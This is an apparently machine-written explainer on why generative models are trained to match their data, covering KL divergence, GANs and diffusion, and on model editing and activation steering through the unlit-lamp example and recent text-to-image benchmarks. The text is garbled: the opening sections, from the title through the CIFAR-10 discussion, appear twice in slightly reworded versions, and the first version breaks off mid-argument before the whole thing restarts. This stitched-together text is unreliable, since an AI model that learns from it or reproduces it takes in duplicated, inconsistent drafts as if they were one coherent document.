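# Steering and editing generative models beyond their training data

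## Why is a generative model trained to match its data?

A generative model produces new text, images or other data by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Chatbots and programs that turn captions into pictures are built on generative models. Engineers train such a model on a very large collection of examples, and the training pushes it towards producing each output as often as it occurs in the source of those examples. This is called distribution matching.

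People often want a generative model to match its training data, but sometimes a designer wants something that the examples show rarely, wrongly, or not at all, and more data of the same sort will not supply it. Two families of methods address this after a model's main training is over. Model editing changes the numbers stored in the model during training, while activation steering leaves those unchanged and changes the numbers the model computes as it runs. Both depart from distribution matching, and explaining why nearly everyone starts with matching takes a little mathematics.

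### A distribution to draw from

*Generative Models of Images* (Isola, 2023), the write-up of a short talk at MIT, describes an image generator as a classifier run in reverse. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "bird", while a generator takes the label and returns a picture. This is difficult because each picture has one correct label, but each label has a huge number of correct pictures. A picture of a bird could show a robin, a parrot, or the same robin facing the other way. Generators deal with this by taking random numbers, called latent variables, as an extra input. Isola compares them to dice, where one roll produces the robin and the next a blue bird.

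A trained generator defines a probability distribution over all possible images, rather than storing a picture of a bird. A digital image is a grid of numbers, with dimensions of height times width times three colour channels (Lu, 2026, *Generative Models*). The distribution assigns a probability to each possible grid, and sampling means drawing one grid according to those probabilities.

One reason to train a model to match its data, rather than to output a single best guess, is that the average of several plausible pictures is usually not plausible itself. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) gives an example from video prediction. Researchers trained a network to predict the next frame of a video of a turning head, and scored it by the squared difference between its guess and the true frame. The head could turn in many slightly different ways, so the guess with the lowest expected error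 was the average of all the possible frames. In that average, the ears practically vanished and the eyes blurred. A model that represents the whole distribution of possible frames can generate a sharp image of one of them.

Engineers want the model to match the data distribution, which is how often different texts or images occur in the source of the training data. Nobody can write this distribution down, and engineers only have samples from it.

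### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The model is a neural network, which computes its output in a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large table of numbers called weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and afterwards they stay fixed while the model runs. The activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input, so they vary from prompt to prompt.

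Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their activations have a convenient layout. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this vector has 768 numbers, a figure from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads fetch information from the vectors at other positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) does further computation at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that is already there:

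vector after layer ℓ = token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the "residual stream" is so named because a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Transformers also normalise the vector as they go, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) omits this step from its equation as an approximation. After the last layer, one more table of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

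Because of the addition, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, the output of any component can influence any later component, however many layers lie between them. A vector added from outside can do the same, which makes this important for steering.

### From likelihood to KL divergence

An example x has probability p(x) under the data distribution and q(x) under the model. Changing the model's weights changes q but not p.

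The oldest recipe for choosing the weights is maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole training set, which for N independent examples is the product q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_N). Engineers look for the weights that make this product as large as possible. A product of many small numbers is awkward on a computer, so they take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights where they were. Dividing by N and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the average of −ln q(x) over the training examples. With more and more examples this average approaches the cross-entropy:

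H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The sum is over all possible x. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The less probability the model assigns to an example, the more that example adds to the cross-entropy.

Even a perfect model does not score zero, because the data themselves are varied. Its score would be the entropy of the data, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). The amount by which a real model exceeds that floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

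KL(p ‖ q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The entropy term does not depend on the weights, so the weights that minimise the cross-entropy also minimise the KL divergence and maximise the likelihood. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) derives this result for generative models in general, and *Triple-to-Text* (2019) states it for language models.

The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when q and p are the same distribution. This follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. The sum Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)], which is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, is therefore at most Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1], and that is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So the best possible model under this objective is an exact copy of the data distribution, and a model can't get a better score by being more useful or more accurate than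 the data.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction used here affects what the model learns. If the model gives zero probability to some kind of example that occurs in the data, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) calls the resulting pressure "mode covering", because the model has to spread some probability over everything in the data, including what its developers would rather it left out. The model is penalized only indirectly for producing things that never occur in the data. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability it assigns to those things leaves less for what does occur.

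Goodfellow notes, however, that with a finite training set, maximising the likelihood is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on the training examples. A model that fully minimised this divergence would only reproduce those examples. Engineers guard against this by measuring the loss on examples kept out of training.

### Nine lit lamps in ten

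Suppose that 90% of the bedroom pictures in a collection show a lit lamp and 10% an unlit one, and ignore everything else in the pictures. A model that draws a lit lamp with probability q has a cross-entropy of

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln (1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9 / q = 0.1 / (1 − q), so q = 0.9. The best model copies the 90/10 split, and its score of 0.325 nats is the entropy of that split. Suppose a designer wants half the bedrooms lit and half dark, perhaps because customers want to see both. A model with that 50/50 split scores ln 2, or 0.693 nats, on the same data. The difference of 0.368 nats is the KL divergence from the data to the designer's model.

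| Model's share of lit lamps | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.144 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The penalty of 0.368 applies to each picture and appears in an exponent, so its effect grows quickly with the number of pictures. For a hundred pictures, ninety of them lit, the copying model gives the collection a probability about 10¹⁶ times as high as the designer's model does.

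The objective depends only on the 90-10 split in the data, so it makes no difference whether people leave their lamps on or photographers switch them on for the shot. The designer's preference isn't part of the objective either, and a model that matched it instead of the data would have a loss 0.368 nats higher.

### Three ways to the same target

Language models are trained on this objective almost literally. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per token. Training a network to minimise −ln of the probability it gives each actual next token therefore maximises the likelihood of whole texts. Suppose that "The lamp by the bed was" continues with "on" nine times in ten and "off" otherwise. A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of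 0.105 nats when "on" follows and 2.303 nats when "off" does, and the average is again 0.325.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to match their data without computing any likelihood. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator receives a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to distinguish real pictures from generated ones and improving the generator's ability to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], where p is the data distribution and q is the generator's. With the designer's 50/50 generator, this discriminator rates a lit bedroom as real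 with probability 0.9 / 1.4, about 64%, and an unlit one with probability 0.1 / 0.6, about 17%. The generator can then lower its loss by drawing more lit lamps, until it reaches 90/10 and the discriminator outputs one half for every picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has its optimum only where the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. The game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that this divergence compares each of the two distributions with their mixture. The proof assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator of unlimited capacity, and Goodfellow concedes in his tutorial that the convergence argument does not carry over to real networks. In the original paper, he and his colleagues warn that a generator can turn many different random inputs into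 the same output. Such a generator might never draw an unlit bedroom.

Diffusion models, which took over from GANs in image generation, learn to remove noise from pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) adds random noise to a training picture in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the picture is left. A network receives the picture at a randomly chosen step and predicts the noise in it, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. It is less obvious that this method matches the distribution of the training data. Suppose the lamp is lit in nine out of ten training pictures of a bedroom, and a noisy picture no longer shows whether it is on. The prediction with the lowest squared error is an average that gives the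 lit lamp nine times the weight of the unlit one. If the network is exact at every step, the random noise in each run determines which lamp appears, and it is lit in nine runs out of ten.

Ho and colleagues formally link training to matching the data through an upper bound on −ln q(x). The bound is a sum of KL divergences between the true reverse of each noising step and the model's version of it. They then simplify the loss by dropping the weights that the bound attaches to the different steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, training on the exact bound gave at most 3.70 bits per number in the image, while training on the simplified loss gave 3.75, a slightly worse match as measured by likelihood. But the simplified loss produced far better pictures, lowering FID, a score that compares statistics of generated and real pictures, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better).

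That seems to be a flaw in the explanation, since the people who built the best image models deliberately gave up likelihood. I would call it a small flaw if this were a matter of taste, but there is a theorem that bears on the question.

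## Why is a generative model trained to match its data?

A generative model produces new text, images or other data by sampling from a learned probability distribution. Chatbots and programs that turn captions into pictures both use generative models. Training on a very large collection of examples pushes the model to produce outputs as often as they occur in the source of those examples. This is called distribution matching.

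People often want a generative model to match its training data. Sometimes, though, a designer wants something that the examples show rarely, wrongly or not at all, and more data of the same kind won't supply it. Two families of methods address this after a model's main training is over. Model editing changes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Activation steering keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it runs. Both depart from distribution matching, which is where nearly everyone starts, for reasons that take a little mathematics to explain.

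### A distribution to draw from

*Generative Models of Images* (Isola, 2023), the write-up of a short talk at MIT, describes an image generator as the inverse of a classifier. A classifier takes a picture and returns a label such as "bird", while a generator takes the label and returns a picture. Generating is difficult because one label has a huge number of correct pictures, such as a robin, the same robin facing the other way, or a parrot. Generators deal with this by taking random numbers, called latent variables, as an extra input. Isola compares them to dice, where one roll produces the robin and the next a blue bird.

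A digital image is a grid of numbers, height times width times three colour channels, as Lu (2026) explains in *Generative Models*. A trained image generator defines a probability distribution over all possible grids, rather than containing a picture of, say, a bird. Sampling means drawing one grid according to those probabilities.

One reason to train a generative model to match its data is that a network trained to output its single best guess can blur the possible answers together. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, gives an example from video prediction. Researchers trained a network to predict the next frame of a film of a moving head, and scored it by the squared difference between its guess and the true frame. The head could move in many slightly different ways, and the guess with the lowest expected error was the average of all of them. An average of plausible pictures is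 usually not plausible itself, and in this one the ears practically vanished and the eyes blurred. A model that represents the whole spread of possible frames can pick one and draw it sharply.

Engineers want the model to have the data distribution, which is how often different texts or images occur in the source of the training data. Nobody can write this distribution down, and only samples from it are available.

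### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The model is a neural network made of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The entries in these tables are the weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, and afterwards they stay fixed while the model runs. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute for a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt.

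Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their activations have a convenient layout. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, this vector has 768 numbers, a figure from *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads fetch information from the vectors at other positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) does further computation at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that is already there:

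vector after layer ℓ = token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

This running vector is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the way each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. Later papers credit this view of transformers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic. (Transformers also normalise the vector as they go, a step that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leaves out as an approximation.) After the last layer, another table of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

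Because of this addition, the output of any component can influence any later component, however many layers lie between them, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. The same is true of a vector added from outside, which makes this important for steering.

### From likelihood to KL divergence

p(x) is the probability of an example x under the data distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the model. Changing the model's weights changes q but not p.

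The oldest recipe for choosing the weights is maximum likelihood. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the whole training set, which for n independent examples is the product q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(xₙ). Engineers look for the weights that make this product as large as possible. A product of many small numbers is awkward on a computer, so they take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and leaves the best weights where they were. Dividing by n and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the average of −ln q(x) over the training examples. With more and more examples this average approaches the cross-entropy:

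H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

The sum runs over all possible x. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The less probability the model gave an example, the more that example adds to the cross-entropy.

Even a perfect model does not score zero, because the data themselves are varied. Its score would be the entropy of the data, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). The amount by which a real model exceeds that floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

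KL(p ‖ q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The entropy term does not depend on the weights, so the weights that minimise the cross-entropy also minimise the KL divergence and maximise the likelihood. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) derives this result for generative models in general, and *Triple-to-Text* (2019) states it for language models.

The KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when q and p are the same distribution. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which holds for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting q(x) / p(x) for t and averaging over p gives Σ p(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)] ≤ Σ p(x) [q(x) / p(x) − 1] ≤ 1 − 1 = 0. The first sum is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. So the best model under this objective is an exact copy of the data distribution, and a model that is more useful or more accurate than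 the data scores no better.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction matters here. If the model gives zero probability to a kind of example that occurs in the data, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting pressure "mode covering". The model has to give some probability to everything in the data, including what its makers would rather leave out. It is penalized only indirectly for producing things that never occur in the data. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability it gives to those things leaves less for the things that do occur.

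Goodfellow notes that, with a finite training set, maximising the likelihood is exactly the same as minimising the KL divergence from a distribution that puts all its probability on the training examples. In the limit, that would reward a model for reproducing those examples. Engineers check for this by measuring the loss on examples held out of training.

### Nine lit lamps in ten

Suppose that 90% of the bedroom pictures in a collection show a lit lamp and 10% an unlit one, and ignore everything else in the pictures. A model that draws a lit lamp with probability q has a cross-entropy of

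−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln (1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9 / q = 0.1 / (1 − q), so q = 0.9. The best model therefore copies the 90/10 split, and its score is 0.325 nats, the entropy of the lamps. Suppose a designer wants half the bedrooms lit and half dark, perhaps because customers ask to see both. A model with that even split scores ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats is the KL divergence from the data to the designer's model.

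| Model's share of lit lamps | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| 80% | 0.362 | 0.037 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.470 | 0.144 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

The 0.368 is an average difference in log probability per picture, so the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows exponentially with the number of pictures. For a hundred pictures, ninety of them lit, the copying model gives the collection a probability about 10¹⁶ times as high as the designer's model does.

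The calculation is the same whether people leave their lamps on or photographers switch them on for the shot. The objective depends only on the 90/10 split, so a model that matched the designer's preference instead would have an error of 0.368 nats.

### Three ways to the same target

Language models are trained on this objective almost directly. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a text into a product, the probability of the first token times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Training a network to minimise −ln of the probability it gives each actual next token therefore maximises the likelihood of whole texts. Suppose the sentence "The lamp by the bed was" continues with "on" nine times in ten and "off" otherwise. A model that predicts 90/10 has a loss of 0.105 nats when "on"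 follows and 2.303 nats when "off" does, and the average is again 0.325.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to match their data without computing any likelihood. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator receives a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and changing the generator so that the discriminator rates its pictures as real. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], where p is the data distribution and q is the generator's. With the designer's 50/50 generator, this discriminator gives a lit bedroom a probability of 0.9 / 1.4, about 64%, of being real, and an unlit one 0.1 / 0.6, about 17%.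 The generator can therefore lower its loss by producing more lit bedrooms. This advantage disappears only when the generator matches the data's 90/10 split, where the best discriminator outputs one half for every picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game has its optimum only where the generator's distribution equals the data distribution. Along the way, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that it compares each of the two distributions with their mixture. The theory assumes a perfect discriminator and a generator of unlimited capacity, and Goodfellow acknowledges in his tutorial that the convergence argument does not carry over to real networks. The original paper warns that a generator can turn many different random inputs into the same output, in which case it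 might never draw an unlit bedroom.

Diffusion models, which later displaced GANs in most image generation, learn to remove noise from pictures. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) add random noise to a training picture in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the picture is left. A network receives the picture at a randomly chosen step and predicts the noise in it, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Minimizing this loss also trains the model to match the distribution of its data. Suppose the lamp is lit in nine out of ten training bedrooms, and one picture is so noisy that the lamp can't be recovered. The squared error is lowest when the prediction weights a lit lamp over an unlit one by nine to one. If the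 network is exact at every step, nine out of ten generated bedrooms will have a lit lamp.

The formal link is an upper bound on −ln q(x), made up mostly of KL divergences between the true reverse of each noising step and the model's version of it. Ho and colleagues start from this bound, then drop its weights on the different steps because this produces better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, training on the exact bound gave at most 3.70 bits per number in the image, and training on the simplified loss gave at most 3.75, a slightly worse match by likelihood. But the simplified loss reduced the FID, a score that compares statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), from 13.51 to 3.17.

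The builders of a very good image model gave up some likelihood on purpose, but they were still training it to match its data. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) showed that all the common diffusion losses are weighted combinations of likelihood bounds at different noise levels. If the weighting never falls as the noise grows, the loss is exactly such a bound for slightly noisy data. Noise prediction with the popular "cosine" schedule fails that condition. But the weighting only determines which noise levels count most for an imperfect network. At each noise level, the same prediction always has the lowest error, so a perfect network would learn the data distribution under any of these weightings. FID, the score that improved, also measures closeness to the data.

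### Why matching is the default

A generative model can learn from text and images without anyone labelling them, whereas a classifier needs someone to attach the right answer to each example. Goodfellow notes that unlabelled examples are usually easier to obtain. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* that the recent breakthroughs came mostly where models could train on internet-scale data.

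The objective can also be measured. Lai and colleagues point out that the data distribution is unknown, so a practical measure of distance from it has to work from samples alone. Cross-entropy meets this requirement because it can be estimated by averaging −ln q(x) over a batch of examples, without knowing p(x). Computing the same average on held-out examples checks whether the model has memorised its training data. Ho and colleagues report 3.75 bits on unseen pictures against 3.72 on the training pictures, a gap too small for memorisation to explain much of the score.

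Training a model to match its data also means that nobody has to specify what they want. Collecting a million pictures of bedrooms is much easier than writing down, in a form that a computer can score, what makes such a picture good.

The first three reasons are about convenience, while the fourth is about what the model learns. Pictures of a lit lamp in front of a pitch-dark wall are rare, and to give them low probability, a network needs weights that relate the wall's brightness to the lamp. It can then use the same relation in bedrooms that were never photographed. Isola shows such structure in BigGAN, an image generator from 2018. Changing one of its input numbers turned a bird to face another way, and changing another altered the background colour, though the loss has no term for either. However, low loss requires structure that predicts the data, which may not be the structure of the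 world. Manduchi and colleagues complain that current generative models often neglect causes and rely on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training set but may fail outside it.

### No rule and no purpose

Lai and colleagues describe two goals for generative models, realistic output and control over that output. The training objective measures only the first. It has no term for the rule that a lit lamp brightens the wall. If the weights contain that rule, the model learned it as a by-product of training, and the loss provides no way to find or change it.

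The loss also doesn't weight what it measures by how much it matters to anyone. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the model of Ho and colleagues uses 3.75 bits for each. That is some 11,500 bits per picture, or about 8,000 nats, compared with 0.368 nats for the whole disagreement about the lamps. They found that most of the 8,000 nats goes to details that no viewer can perceive.

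Generative models match rare features of their data less well than common ones. If only one bedroom picture in 10,000 had an unlit lamp, a model that drew unlit lamps half as often as it should would lose about 0.00002 nats per picture, so training would do little to correct the error. This fits Manduchi and colleagues' finding that large models still do poorly with information that appears once or a few times in the training data.

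Companies seldom release a model that has only been trained to match its data. Manduchi and colleagues include human feedback on outputs in the standard recipe for today's systems, along with a simple objective and a large dataset. Training on this feedback starts from a model that already matches its data, and it is the first stage where the loss depends on people's judgments of the output.

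## When do designers want something the data do not show?

Data can fall short of what a designer wants in several ways. Sometimes nobody has collected them. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) wanted a program that could switch the lamps in a photograph on and off. Training one in the usual way required many pairs of photographs that differed only in the lighting, and no such collection existed. They took some themselves with a camera on a tripod, but the work was slow and they stopped at 306 pictures, which was enough to test a program but far too few to train one.

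In other cases, the data contain things that nobody wants copied. Many photographs on the web carry a watermark, and a generator trained to match photographs of churches will draw watermarks too, because the training loss treats them like any other part of the image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of such a generator to remove watermarks from its output.

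A language model that matches its training data will repeat popular mistakes, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test described in *aiXamine* (2025), measures this tendency with 817 questions about common misconceptions, on subjects from word origins to religion. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original study. This is roughly what we would expect from the training objective, because a larger network can match its data more closely, mistakes included. A high score on TruthfulQA is now weak evidence that a model avoids these mistakes. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that test questions have leaked into training data, and *HalluLens* warns that some of the official answers are wrong or outdated.

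Facts also change after people write them down. In 2018 the king of Swaziland renamed his country Eswatini. Decades of books and newspapers use the old name, so a model that matches how often each name appears in them will keep using the old one. Adding more text from those decades would make the problem worse.

Designers also want things that the data show only rarely. Advertisers like to photograph clocks at ten past ten, so pictures of a clock at 7:15 are scarce by comparison. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked four open image generators for 48 times in 20 styles. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. Hands set at random would achieve this about once in 900 tries, and their average error would be 90 degrees, about the same as the models'. In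 a separate count, where the requested times also varied, 48% of the readable clocks from the open model Flux.2 and 47% of those from Google's Nano Banana showed ten past ten.

A feature can also be common in pictures but rare in captions. Most bedside lamps in daytime photographs are off, but few people would mention this in a caption, so few training examples pair the words "unlit lamp" with a picture of one.

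### The unlit lamp

David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says in his talks that his group couldn't get popular text-prompted image generators to produce an ordinary picture of a bedroom with its lamps off, however they worded the request. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the story down and tried the same request on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. He asked for a bedroom with unlit lamps, then a bedroom with lamps that are turned off, then a dark bedroom with unlit lamps. One attempt came close, but the whole room was dark, which he didn't want.

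The group did get unlit lamps from a different model, a StyleGAN2 network trained on pictures of bedrooms. Cui and colleagues, including Bau, report this result in a paper about relighting photographs. The paper does not cover the prompting, and its generator could not be prompted because it takes only random numbers as input.

This generator has 5,120 channels, each of them a single number that controls one of the network's internal feature maps. To find a channel for lamps, the group generated a dozen bedrooms, picked one in which a lamp lit up a wall, and marked the lit patch of wall by hand. They then set each channel to zero in turn, redrew the picture, and scored the channel by how much the marked patch had changed:

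score = Σ |x − x′|, summed over the pixels in the patch

Here x is the original picture and x′ is the redrawn one. The channel with the highest score controlled the lamps, and changing that one value made them brighter or dimmer in other generated bedrooms too. The researchers overwrote an activation and left the weights unchanged, so this is closer to activation steering, though Marks presents it as model editing.

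Brightening worked better than dimming. When the group pushed the channel to negative values, the generator often painted an unrealistic dark patch over the lamp. To fix this, they trained a second network on pairs of pictures from the GAN, teaching it to turn a plain picture into a brightened one. In half of the training examples they reversed the pair, so that the network also learned to dim lamps. It switched lamps off more cleanly, although the group could judge this only by eye. Their measured comparison covers only switching lamps on, because a test photograph with every light off would have been pitch black.

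Marks likes the example but has three reservations about it:

- **Secondary light.** In the pictures he had seen, the lamp dimmed while the light it cast on the wall stayed the same. Bau's group had found about 20 further units for subtler lighting effects. This is a little surprising, given that the published search picked its channel by the effect on a lit wall.
- **Two lamps.** In a room with two lamps, both changed together, and the group found no unit for just one of them. The paper does contain a workaround. Cui and colleagues changed the channel only in a region around the largest lamp, with the effect fading towards the edge, and in their example the left lamp brightened while the right one stayed as it was.
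- **Fine-tuning.** The obvious alternative was to train a generator a little further on pictures of unlit lamps. As far as Marks knew, nobody had tried, and he expected it to work.

The prompts and the channel were also tested on different models: the prompts failed on DALL-E 2, and the channel worked on the bedroom GAN. Marks thinks it very likely that DALL-E 2 could draw an unlit lamp in some sense, but nobody changed an activation in DALL-E 2 to find out. Someone using the bedroom GAN could probably have kept generating pictures until one came out with its lamps off. The example shows that a single number inside a network can control something that people struggled to describe in words to other networks, but it doesn't show that editing works better than prompting.

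### Which plain requests still fail?

DALL-E 2 is long out of date. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, an older test of whether the requested objects and colours appear, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. But models still make mistakes when asked for something to be absent or switched off. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) gives "a desk without a lamp" and "an unlit lamp on the table" as examples of prompts that often fail. When people checked pictures from two open models for the paper, the feature that the prompt ruled out was still visible in 87.3% of them. The models mostly drew the feature whether the prompt asked for it or ruled it out, and almost never drew it only when told to leave it out.

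Two closed models, GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, scored only about 0.09 out of 1 on an automatic measure, though this was more than three times what the open models scored. The measure is harsh, because its programs counted 0.5% of cases as full successes, while human judges counted 6.2% of the same cases. The judges also saw no pictures from closed models. Commercial systems clearly still have a problem, but its size is uncertain.

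Negated prompts might fail just because they are more complicated. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing prompts that name the same objects, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Across eleven open models, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% without negation to 31.3% with it. A model that picked one of the test's ten colours at random would avoid red 90% of the time, so naming a colour in order to exclude it evidently makes it more likely. But accuracy on whether two objects are near each other barely changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%.

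Prompts that contradict ordinary experience are hard too. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on prompts that change a law of the real world and describe the picture that should result. All 14 scored lower on these than on matching prompts about the world as it is. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, the open model Qwen-Image fell from 0.80 to 0.38, and Google's own Nano Banana Pro fell from 0.93 to 0.76. With a second judge, from Alibaba, Nano Banana Pro fell further, from 0.95 to 0.67.

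Hu and colleagues looked for the hardest prompts they could find, including one that asks for a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score. Nano Banana Pro did best among the image generators and met every requirement on 27.8% of the prompts that contradict common sense. But some of these failures come from misunderstanding the request rather than from being unable to draw the picture. When a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, the image model fully satisfied 33.0% of all the benchmark's prompts, up from 14.9%. Its weights were the same in both runs, so it could already draw many of the pictures it had failed to produce from the original prompts.

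### What counts as beyond the training data?

The phrase "beyond the training distribution" covers three different things. The mildest is a change in how often familiar things appear. A designer who wants half of all generated bedrooms to be dark, when one in ten is dark in the data, is asking for more of something the data already show. The unlit lamp is another example, if most lamps in daytime photographs are off.

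Designers take a bigger step when they ask for a new combination of parts that the model has learned separately. Bau and colleagues edited a generator of horse pictures so that the horses wear hats, taking the first hat from a rider in another picture. Current models can do much of this without editing. Lei and colleagues asked ten open models for 113 pairs of things that seldom occur together, and for common pairs as a comparison. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones. For most of the models, this drop is much smaller than the drop when a law of nature changes.

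Neither of these has a sharp boundary for text. The softmax function makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, and an exponential is never zero, so every token, and therefore every string, has a probability above zero. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which is so small that nobody will ever see the model produce it by chance. Many programs also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some strings impossible in practice. But in the model's distribution before any tokens are discarded, an edit that yields a "new" sentence has raised its probability from tiny to noticeable.

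The third meaning is that an edit or a steering vector can put the model's activations into a state that no ordinary input produces. A language model accepts a finite number of prompts, while a vector of real numbers can take infinitely many values, so most possible vectors correspond to no prompt. This doesn't establish that a particular steering vector leads to such a state, and the output may not reveal it, because a strange internal state could still produce an ordinary sentence or picture. The dark patches over the lamps might be a sign of such a state in the bedroom GAN, but they don't prove it.

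### Choosing rules or supplying examples

Bau and colleagues argue that training limits a network to imitating data that people already have, and that designers should be able to build models of worlds with whatever rules they want. They compare training to natural selection and rewriting to genetic engineering. A programmer who trains a network chooses the objective and the data but must accept whatever mechanisms emerge. Rewriting lets a person choose the mechanism directly, even if it matches no data set and improves no overall score.

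Bau and colleagues also argue that editing the model is practical because one edit changes every picture it generates afterwards, so nobody has to retouch the pictures one at a time. Their method needs only a handful of examples, sometimes just one, and takes about eight seconds on a single graphics card. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning works poorly with so few examples because it can adjust so many weights that the network memorizes the examples instead of learning the rule behind them. They report that their method outperforms several fine-tuning methods on their own tasks.

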